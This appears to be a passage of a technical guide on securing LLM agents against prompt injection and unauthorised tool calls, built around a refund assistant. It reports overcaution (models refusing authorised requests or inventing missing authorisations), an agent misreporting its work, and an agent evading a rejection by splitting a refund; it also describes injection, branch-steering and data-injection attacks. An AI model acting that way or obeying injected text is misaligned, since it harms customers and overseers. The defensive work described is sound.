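The action selector is the simplest and least flexible. A shop could use it for an assistant that only sends customers a link to their last order or the password-change page. The model never receives emails or web pages, so text hidden in them can't affect it.

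A plan-then-execute design allows more. If a user asks the model to send today's schedule to their boss, the model plans one call to read the calendar and another to send an email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can change the email's content, but it can't add a third call. This protection works only if code enforces the plan. Just adding a plan to the prompt may not help the model finish its task. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that, in a simulated household with no attackers, DeepSeek-V4 completed 48.0% of tasks when its prompt included a plan, and 91.8% when software carried out the best of several planning methods.

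In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of map-reduce, an assistant collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. For each file, a separate model call returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file included, but could do the same by sending a fake invoice.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a way to keep hostile text away from the privileged model, which proposes tool calls. If a separate, quarantined model finds an email address in a document, code stores the address in a variable and shows the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can propose sending a file to that variable, and code fills in the address when the call runs. But if hostile text in the document leads the quarantined model to return an attacker's address, the file still goes to the attacker.

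Context minimisation guards against hostile requests by deleting the user's message before a model writes the reply. For example, someone might ask a car dealer's assistant for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the message into a database search for current offers, and code then deletes the message. The model that writes the reply receives only the offers. As Willison notes, this works only if the results contain none of the original text. If a medical assistant deletes a patient's message but keeps its own summary of the symptoms, the summary could still contain an injection.

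### Whose request can the planner trust?

The plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns all assume that the request given to the planning model is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user has little reason to attack their own inbox. The shop can't assume this, because the customer writing the message may be an attacker.

Its developers can solve this by writing the plan themselves: find the order, check the rules, pay or decline, and reply. The customer's message then supplies only an order, an item and a reason. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a furniture shop's assistant. They first consider a classifier that rejects messages unrelated to furniture, but an attacker can put a relevant question and an irrelevant one in the same message. They then suggest a fixed list of permitted requests, which would block some legitimate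 requests that nobody thought of.

Another approach is for a monitor outside the model to withdraw every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, and never restore any of them. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an injection then reveals nothing that the same plan wouldn't have revealed without the injection. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection causes a single call and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing.

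The timing of the withdrawal matters. If the agent reads the hostile email and then private data before it loses its email tool, an injection can make it send the data before the tool is withdrawn. Dongol also warns that a monitor that blocks every call would count as secure by this definition, so developers have to measure usefulness separately. The shop could use this rule for an assistant that summarises the day's complaints for a manager, but not for one that must read a complaint and then pay a refund.

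### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known version of the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL handles a request to take Bob's address from the user's latest email and remind Bob of the next day's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract an address and sends the reminder there.
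2. A custom interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and marks it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model returns an address. The interpreter marks this as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before the interpreter sends the reminder, it checks a policy that allows emails only to trusted recipients. If the address isn't a known one, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

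The marks, called capabilities, record where a piece of data came from and who may read it. They deal with the main weakness of the dual LLM pattern, because if hostile text changes an address, the address still carries an untrusted mark. The check is deterministic and doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, though, and users who get too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading them.

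### How much security, at what cost?

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplace, banking, chat and travel applications, plus attacks hidden in the data that tools return. The original CaMeL paper reported a completion rate of 67%, according to Tallam and Miller. Later tests found lower rates. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, an old model. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL through an adapter, alongside two other defences. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with and without CaMeL's policies.

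| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys*, no defence | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| *AgentSys*, CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% |
| *SecureClaw*, CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, CaMeL without policies | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, CaMeL with policies | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |

CaMeL's record against these attacks is excellent, but it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the other two defences in *SecureClaw*, which each completed 59 of 97. Of the 629 attacks, one of those two defences let through 4 and the other let through 24. A company could reasonably prefer either to CaMeL if a successful attack would do it little harm.

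Policies account for part of the lost utility. In Garby and colleagues' tests, they cut the share of tasks completed from about two-thirds to 37.5%, although the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points because there were only 16 different tasks. Fixed plans also reduce utility. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on the industrial maintenance tasks, the completion rate was still 21.6 percentage points lower on average across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points.

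Most of these failures happened because the need for another action became clear only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent can add a step at that point, but a CaMeL program can't unless the model foresaw the situation. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes such designs as less suitable for long tasks like software engineering, where an agent must keep revising its approach. A refund follows nearly the same steps every time, so the shop should lose much less than these averages suggest.

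Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, shows that better policies can recover some of the loss. It also tracks where data came from, but its programs can explicitly approve a particular use of untrusted data, such as paying a bill from a file, before they read the file. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

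### What a fixed plan can't prevent

No tracking system can stop that last attack and still carry out the user's request. In general, if an agent's job is to act on outside text, whoever controls the text has some control over the action. A fixed plan to reply to an email has the same weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how an attacker's email could, without changing the plan or the recipient, lead an assistant to search for private information and hide it in the reply in invisible characters.

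A plan can also give too much control to the data the agent reads. One of the banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs of CaMeL without policies, the model wrote a program with a branch for each available tool. Although the program was fixed before the agent read the file, the hostile file's contents could still determine which tool it called.

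In branch steering, an attacker influences which of a program's planned branches runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A sensible plan for visiting a website includes closing the cookie pop-up. The researchers disguised an advertisement as such a pop-up, and the agent clicked on it. Cross-checks by other models didn't reliably stop these attacks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds separate limits for each branch, with permissions that expire when the program moves to another branch.

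Foerster and colleagues report that their version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without CaMeL, the protected agent solved 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. The first-attempt result is more relevant to an assistant that issues real refunds, because it can't make five attempts and keep the best one.

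False data can be as harmful as false instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that present false information as genuine data. The attacks succeeded in 23.1% of cases against CaMeL with normal policies and in none with a stricter setting that also tracks how untrusted data affects a program's conditions. Complete policies of that kind are harder to write for real applications.

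Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, CaMeL marks only the variables that a program changes, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. These are faults in one implementation, and Garby and colleagues proved that their own system doesn't have them.

The protection can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first fetched data on job applicants from a database, the second summarised it, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary. The third agent treated the summary as trusted because it arrived as part of its request, and emailed the data to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. On a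 version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the fix. Without CaMeL, the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1.

### A design for the refund assistant

The shop can handle refunds with a simpler system than CaMeL. A model without tools can read the customer's message and return an order number, an item from that order and one of five reasons. Code then looks up the price, the delivery date and the original payment method, applies the rules and issues the refund with an idempotency key. It writes the reply from a template. An injection can change only the three values the model returns. If code also checks that the customer owns the order, an attacker can do little more than lie about their own purchase, which is possible without a language model too.

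This design makes the shop's assistant less flexible. It can't send a replacement lid, split a refund between two cards or answer a question that the template doesn't cover, so customers who need those things have to wait for a member of staff. That is probably a good trade if most messages are routine refund requests, but it would be a poor one for an office assistant whose users expect it to handle requests that nobody planned for.

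## Who decides whether a proposed action is allowed?

A narrow refund tool can still refund another customer's order. To issue refunds, the shop's assistant needs a credential for the payment service, such as a secret key that proves a program may use it. The simplest choice is one key that works for every order. If a customer then asks for a refund on order 7310, which belongs to someone else, and the model proposes it, the payment service pays because the key is valid.

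The computer scientist Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 and named it the confused deputy. A program acts for someone with less authority than it has, but uses its own authority where only theirs should count. This can happen without an attacker, for example when someone mistypes an order number. Language models are especially prone to it because the customer's request, the order record and a stranger's email all reach them as text.

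Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three common frameworks for connecting models to tools: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools the model can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are allowed before running it. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's standard code changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's because the call named a real tool and a correctly formatted account. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report this as a security flaw, since the frameworks are designed for developers to add the check themselves.

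*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in four related open-source systems that connect agents to chat channels. None of them gives the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of what the sender may do. OpenClaw, the best-known of the four, assumes a single trusted operator. That is reasonable for a person who runs an assistant on their own accounts, but not for a shop whose assistant serves thousands of people with different rights.

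### From login to log entry

The remedy is to give the assistant only the rights of the person it is acting for, and to have code check every call.

1. The customer logs in. The shop's code stores the customer's number in the session, where the model can't change it.
2. The code obtains a credential that covers only this customer's orders. The model never receives the credential.
3. The model proposes a refund on order 7310, and code intercepts the call before the refund tool runs.
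4. The code compares the call with the shop's policy, a set of rules that the shop has written in advance.
5. The code allows the refund, denies it or escalates it to a member of staff.
6. The code logs the customer, the call, the decision and the rule behind it.

The first step is harder for emails, because anyone can forge a sender's address. The assistant could answer general questions by email but send a login link before it discusses an order or pays a refund.

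In the fourth step, the code needs to look at more than the tool's name.

| What the code checks | Where the facts come from | Rule in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The session's permissions | Customers can request refunds but can't change prices |
| Arguments | The call and the order record | At most $200, to the original payment method |
| Resource | The order database and the login session | The order belongs to the customer who is logged in |
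| Context | The clock and the refund history | Within 30 days of delivery, and no earlier refund for the item |

A request to refund a stranger's order should be denied, while a request for a $260 refund that the shop owes should go to staff.

The Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke (2026) describes in *Before the Tool Call*, is an open specification for checks of this kind. A passport is a signed record of what an agent may do and within which limits. Uchibeke writes the check as a function,

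authorize(*T*, *P*, *Π*) → (*D*, *L*),

where *T* is the tool call, *P* the passport and *Π* the policy. The results are a decision *D* (allow, deny or escalate) and a log entry *L*. No model takes part, so the same inputs always give the same decision. If the passport has expired or the policy is missing, the code denies the call, which engineers call failing closed. The hosted version takes a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding the network trip to the server, which a customer waiting for a reply would hardly notice.

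The specification includes escalation, but the accompanying software did not yet implement it in March 2026. The paper's sample refund policy checks the amount, currency and reason for the refund, but not who owns the order. A shop would also have to add that check to prevent the assistant from refunding another customer's order.

### The right tool with the wrong recipient

An allowlist lists the tools that an agent may call, and code rejects calls to any others. It would prevent the refund assistant from changing prices, but not from issuing improper refunds. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) illustrates the weakness with a user who authorises one payment of $100 to BillPay. Hostile text in a tool's output then leads the model to propose paying $100 to Mallory instead. The tool is the same, so an allowlist lets the payment through. All the violating cases in AgentPolicyForge were of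 this type.

ToolFence grants permission for a particular payment instead of for the payment tool in general. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, how often the agent may use it and a rule for every argument. The rule may require the exact value the user gave, or a value from a named source, such as the payee on a bill the user pointed to. Arguments that don't affect security can take any value.

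Ordinary code then compares each proposed call with these permissions. The payment to BillPay matches and the one to Mallory doesn't. A second payment to BillPay fails too, because the permission covers only one payment. The code checks the permission and reserves its single use in one step.

Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time with no defence and 5.1% with ToolFence. Removing the rules for arguments raised the rate to 24.0%. Those rules barely reduced the agent's usefulness. Under attack, it completed 44.3% of its users' tasks with them and 45.0% without them.

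Another experiment measured how many of 285 unauthorised proposals got through as the researchers added checks. Checking only the tool let through 89%. Adding a check on the source of the arguments reduced this to 81%, adding the stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and adding the number of uses reduced it to under 2%. The last two checks produced the largest drops, but the size of those drops depends partly on how many wrong-stage proposals and repeats of used permissions the researchers had added to the test set.

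ToolFence also kept the agent more useful than CaMeL did. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, no attack succeeded against either, but the agent completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks with ToolFence, 43.1% with CaMeL and 66.3% with no defence. ToolFence was much less effective against attacks that spread their instructions over many records so that the harmful step looks like a normal part of the task. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks succeeded, down from 76.3% without a defence.

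### Can a model write the policy?

The first list of permissions may omit a step that the task needs. In ToolFence, a second model reviews such cases and can grant the missing permission. When Li and colleagues removed this review, the share of tasks completed under attack fell to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence.

Mellafe Zuvic would not allow either model to do this. In ScopeGate, his own policy checker, no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because an injection that corrupts the call could corrupt the rules too. ToolFence reduces this danger by keeping outside text away from the model that writes the initial permissions. However, the reviewing model receives the proposed call, which an attacker may have influenced. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes grants permissions that are too broad.

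Like the planning patterns described earlier, ToolFence trusts the user's request, which the shop can't do. If a customer writes "refund $500 to this account", permissions based on that message alone would allow the payment the shop wants to prevent. The five proposals that passed every check in the experiment above had a similar cause. They all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The shop therefore has to write the rules itself.

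### Credentials that expire

A key that works for any order, indefinitely, does a lot of damage if someone steals or misuses it. A scoped credential works only for certain actions or resources, and an expiring one stops working after a set time. Computer security has long had a strict version of this idea, the capability, which is a token that grants one specific permission. (CaMeL uses the same word for its labels on data.)

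*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies capabilities to agents. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine checks it and, if it passes, issues a signed token for that action. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already have permission to look up the balance, and the recipient can't come solely from untrusted text. Before the tool runs, a separate gateway checks the token's signature, expiry and remaining uses, and whether it matches the agent and the call. In the shop, such a token might permit one refund on order 7310 within the next 30 seconds.

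A token's short lifetime helps mainly against theft. An injection can act while the token is still valid, so the checks before issuing it matter more. In one scripted scenario, limits on time and number of calls alone let through eight calls before the allowance ran out. AGENTCAP blocked all three malicious calls in that scenario and still completed the intended task.

Capabilities also make it possible to pass on part of a permission safely. Let a token allow action *a* on resource *r*, with *b* uses, expiry time *e* and *d* further handovers. A token derived from it, marked with a prime, is valid only if

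*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

If the shop splits its assistant into a coordinator and a payment agent, the coordinator can hand over the right to make one refund on order 7310. It can't turn this into a right to refund order 7311, or to refund order 7310 twice. The chain of handovers has to end because *d* falls with each one.

On AgentDojo, AGENTCAP reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there were no attacks, it also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed, by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each setting once and didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence. They also consulted the descriptions of the users' tasks while writing the policies. A shop can't see future requests when it writes its policies, so it should expect to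 block more legitimate ones.

In Progent, a model writes the policy for each task. In tests with GPT-4o, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP but completed fewer ordinary tasks (68.0% compared with 78.4%). It often failed because its policies ruled out legitimate values that the model hadn't anticipated.

AGENTCAP's trust scores would need adjusting for a shop. Each agent starts with a score of 0.8 and loses 30% of it with every denied call. After two denials the agent can no longer change anything, and after three it loses all its permissions. If a single agent served every customer, one hostile customer could stop refunds for everybody. Keeping a separate score for each customer's session would avoid this.

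### Standards for agent identity

Shops and their suppliers can't easily share such permissions unless their systems identify an agent and the person it acts for in the same way. In a draft concept paper for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose building on existing standards.

| Standard | What it could do for an agent |
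|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issue tokens that give a program limited access |
| OpenID Connect | Pass on information about who has logged in |
| SPIFFE | Give a running program a cryptographic identity |
| SCIM | Create, update and withdraw identities across several systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Express detailed access rules based on attributes of users and resources |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connect models to tools, with OAuth for authorisation |

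These standards cover identity and access better than they cover individual actions. According to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, MCP's specification covers access to a server but doesn't standardise checks on the purpose of each call or the source of its arguments. An OAuth token might establish that the assistant can request refunds for a particular customer, but the shop's own code still has to check that the kettle arrived less than 30 days ago.

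Booth and colleagues leave several difficult questions open, including how to define least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict and how to link its actions to a human's approval. They also exclude outside agents that come from untrusted sources from the initial project, but a shop will have to handle these as soon as customers send their own AI agents to ask for refunds.

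Progress has been slow. According to the listing for Galluzzo's November 2026 talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and the demonstration project is still planned. The law firm Pillsbury says NIST's work in this area isn't binding but often influences financial supervisors and buyers. Meanwhile, a shop whose customers already log in to its website can use that login and its existing access rules.

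### Two policies for a simulated bank

Uchibeke's company runs a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. The contest's results look like strong evidence for checking calls in code.

| | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any recipient, high limits | No permitted capabilities, limit of $0 |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

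The same checking code ran at both levels of the contest, although Uchibeke presents level 1 as showing what happens when the model is the main defence. At level 1, the code received 586 proposed transfers and allowed 581 because the policy permitted almost anything. The contest therefore compares a permissive policy with a restrictive one, rather than enforcement with no enforcement.

A policy with no permissions and a limit of $0 would also stop every honest transfer, just as switching transfers off would. Elsewhere, the paper describes the level 5 policy as allowing transfers to approved recipients within set limits. That would make the result more impressive, but the paper doesn't resolve the contradiction. Participants also chose their own levels, and Uchibeke founded the company that sells the system.

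The result is still useful as a test of the checking code. Participants often persuaded the model to propose a transfer, but nobody at level 5 got one past the check, despite a $5,000 prize. To measure the benefit of enforcement, a study would have to compare two groups under the same realistic policy, one with the policy stated only in the prompt and the other with it enforced in code. Both groups would also need to include honest customers.

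### When the model won't make an authorised call

For SudoBench, Siu and colleagues wrote 135 pairs of scenarios in which the same request is authorised in one version and unauthorised in the other. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The software identifies the memo's author as a verified colleague in one version and as an unverified outsider in the other. A model passes the pair only if it sends the list in the first case and not in the second, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

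They tested ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, in April and May 2026.

| What the system provides | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about sources or permissions | 40% | 61.0% | 5.8% |
| Both kinds of information in the prompt | 86% | 62.9% | 49.3% |
| The same information and a perfect check on calls | 100% | 62.9% | 62.9% |

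The last row is a calculation that counts every unauthorised call as blocked. A perfect check removes all wrongly executed requests, but it can't help when the model never proposes an authorised call. In 22% of the 500 such failures examined, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without mentioning permissions. In another 12%, it claimed that an authorisation was missing when nothing in the input indicated this. Some failures occurred because the test ended each run after five turns. Excluding runs that hit this limit raises the completion rate to 66.7%.

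A reliable check can also change which model is best. With full information in the prompt, Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones, so it got 17.0% of pairs right. If a perfect check blocked every unauthorised action, its score would rise to 79%. GPT-5.4 and three other models completed only 33% to 61% of authorised requests, and a check would hardly improve their scores because they already refused at least 98% of unauthorised ones.

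A perfect check is easier to build when the decision depends on the user's permissions, because code can look them up. If the decision depends on whether a trusted colleague or a stranger's document prompted the call, the system has to track where the instruction came from, as CaMeL does.

In the shop, the equivalent failure is that the model refuses to refund a customer who is owed $64. The fixed refund process described earlier prevents many of these refusals because code, rather than the model, decides whether to pay. The model can still pick the wrong reason.

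### Rules in code or a model with instructions?

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three ways of applying the same policy: formal logic rules, ordinary Python code, and an LLM (gpt-oss-120b) given the rules in its prompt. Each judged all 20 scenarios correctly from the same structured facts about the tools and the task.

This doesn't establish that a model is as dependable as code. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real cases, the true error rate could still be around 14% after 20 correct answers out of 20. Ravindran and Deochake instead designed the scenarios together with the rules. The LLM also judged facts that other software had already extracted, which is easier than judging a hostile email directly.

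When the researchers removed the explicit rules from the LLM's prompt but kept the facts, it got 15 of the 20 right, wrongly denied four and wrongly approved one. When they removed the rules about combinations of actions from the Python code, it approved four workflows that it should have blocked. An example of such a workflow is an agent reading customer records from a database and then updating a project on GitHub, which can send private records to an outside service. The rules made more difference here than whether the LLM or the code applied them, though the LLM also used over 3,000 tokens per decision.

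### Where a correct check still fails

A policy can contain a mistake, like the refund cap mistyped as $2000, and so can the code that enforces it. An early version of ScopeGate denied a payment if the amount exceeded the limit. This let through a payment of NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero, because testing whether NaN is greater than any number returns false. The corrected code requires a finite number between zero and the limit. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass the policy and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each denial and tried again.

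Other policies are incomplete. Some successful attacks on AGENTCAP with GPT-4o used arguments that the policy left unprotected, or values from a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. A policy can also be too strict by accident. AGENTCAP's analysis software found that no agent could delete a customer's record under a sample policy, because the permission to delete both required and excluded a second permission.

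The check must also cover every route to the action. Uchibeke assumes that the agent's software always runs the check before a tool. If a second tool can reach the payment service with the same key, the assistant can use it to bypass a check on the refund tool. A check inside the payment service covers both tools.

Even a complete check can be out of date by the time the action happens. Suppose the code approves a refund for a kettle, and a member of staff refunds it by phone a few seconds later. If the payment service relies on the earlier approval, the customer receives the money twice. The payment service should repeat the check and record the refund in a single step, so that nothing can change in between.

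Permissions can go out of date too. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which facts and approvals each permission depends on. In its example, an agent books flights for two passengers, with a limit of $100 for passenger B. If B's quote rises from $80 to $120, the system asks the user to raise B's limit but leaves passenger A's approval in place. It checks the booking again before carrying it out. It also separates limits that the user can change from business rules that no user can override. In the shop, a customer could ask for a replacement instead of a refund, which should cancel the permission to pay, but couldn't waive the 30-day limit.

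An action can be authorised and still be a mistake. Suppose a customer asks, "Could I get my money back if I returned the kettle?" and the model proposes an immediate refund. The customer owns the order, the kettle cost $64 and arrived twelve days ago, and the money would go to the original card. Every rule allows the payment, although the customer has only asked a question and still has a working kettle.

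## When should a person or a fallback take over?

If a customer only asks about returning a working kettle, an LLM judge might flag a refund as premature, or it might give an uncertain verdict. If the verdict is uncertain, the system can abstain, which means holding back because the evidence is too weak. It can then ask the customer to clarify, send a fixed reply or escalate the case to staff.

### How sure is sure enough?

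Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong and *R* the cost of a review. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, so the system should escalate when

*p* < 1 − *R*/*L*.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold minimises expected cost if the estimate of *p* is accurate. If a review costs $4, the shop should escalate a $64 refund when *p* is below 94%, and a $200 refund when *p* is below 98%.

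The formula also assumes reviewers never make mistakes. If they stop only a share *s* of wrong proposals, the threshold becomes 1 − *R*/(*sL*). A less reliable review is worth less, so if *s* is one half, the threshold for the $64 refund falls to about 88%.

Models are poor at estimating *p* for themselves. Most of the eight that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were overconfident, and their willingness to escalate varied widely. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its likely accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating, and let it reason for longer, its share of cost-optimal choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. However, the prompts in these tests stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be, which is information a customer's email doesn't include.

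*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version where the model should act and one where it should hold back. On average, the models got 80.6% of the tasks that called for action right and 59.1% of those that called for holding back. They were no more careful when the action would change data.

It is safer for code to compare a confidence score with a threshold that the shop has set using past requests with known outcomes. The score has to be lower for wrong proposals than for right ones, which even an accurate model may not produce. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that audit medical records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to qualify for the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

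Strict thresholds also send reviewers many correct answers. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), one method with a 90% confidence threshold referred about 100 questions per model. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the models had answered only 31.3% of these wrongly.

### Ten hours of review a day

Suppose a larger shop's assistant takes 10,000 actions a day and escalates 2% of them. At three minutes each, the 200 reviews take ten hours, which is more than one full-time job even before allowing for breaks and busy periods. If the assistant escalated 5%, the reviews would take 25 hours.

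Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 actions are wrong and that 60 of these are among the 200 escalated. If reviewers stop half of the wrong actions they see, they prevent 30 errors and approve 30. The other 40 errors never reach a reviewer. Counting every escalated error as caught would give 60, twice the number actually prevented.

Escalating more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system escalated everything, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of the actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so it shows what could happen rather than how quickly real people tire.

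An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by submitting many harmless claims before a fraudulent one. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions gave such an attack a 40% chance of success if the system escalated most routine actions. The shop can make this harder by limiting how many cases one customer can have in the queue.

### How many errors do people catch?

Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Four experiments published in 2026 measured how well people do this evaluation.

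Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent were each shown one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command during their session. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

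The other two experiments concerned finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent, using three displays of its work.

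| Experiment | What people had to stop or find | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous commands | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Actions beyond the user's request | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in code | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Wrong answers | 39% to 65%, depending on the display |

The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The company was also comparing them with its own automatic check, which stopped 89% of the same commands. Yan's figure counts a call to the airport to confirm a flight as an error, although 30 of 34 people approved it and many users might welcome it. Without that action, people stopped 68% of the remaining errors. Even so, people missed a substantial share of the errors in every experiment.

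Anthropic's testers also did worse with repetition, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At three minutes per case, a reviewer in the shop would reach 50 cases in two and a half hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have found the error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Cutting the time per review to clear a queue may therefore reduce the number of errors found.

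### Approving one thing and running another

A reviewer can read a request carefully and still approve the wrong action if the request doesn't describe what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Some users had switched off approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. Others saw prompts that contained very little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

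Agents' summaries can be wrong too. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. In the study's last experiment, a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It had no meaningful effect on accuracy, but when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the old display. These figures are rough because there were only 12 participants, but a clearer display may make people more confident in wrong answers without making them more accurate.

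The shop's code should build the approval screen from the proposed call and the order database, without relying on the model's description. For a $260 refund, the reviewer needs to see:

- the amount, item, order and card that the payment service will use;
- the customer's own message and photos;
- the delivery date and any earlier refunds;
- why the case needs approval, here because it exceeds $200;
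- any assumption the model made, such as which of two kettles arrived cracked;
- whether the shop can cancel the refund afterwards, and until when.

The payment service should then accept only the call that the reviewer saw. If the amount or the card changes, the shop needs a new approval.

The reviewer also needs choices beyond yes or no, such as correcting the item or asking the customer for a photo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent might respond to a rejected $260 refund by proposing two of $130.

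### Which decisions deserve a person?

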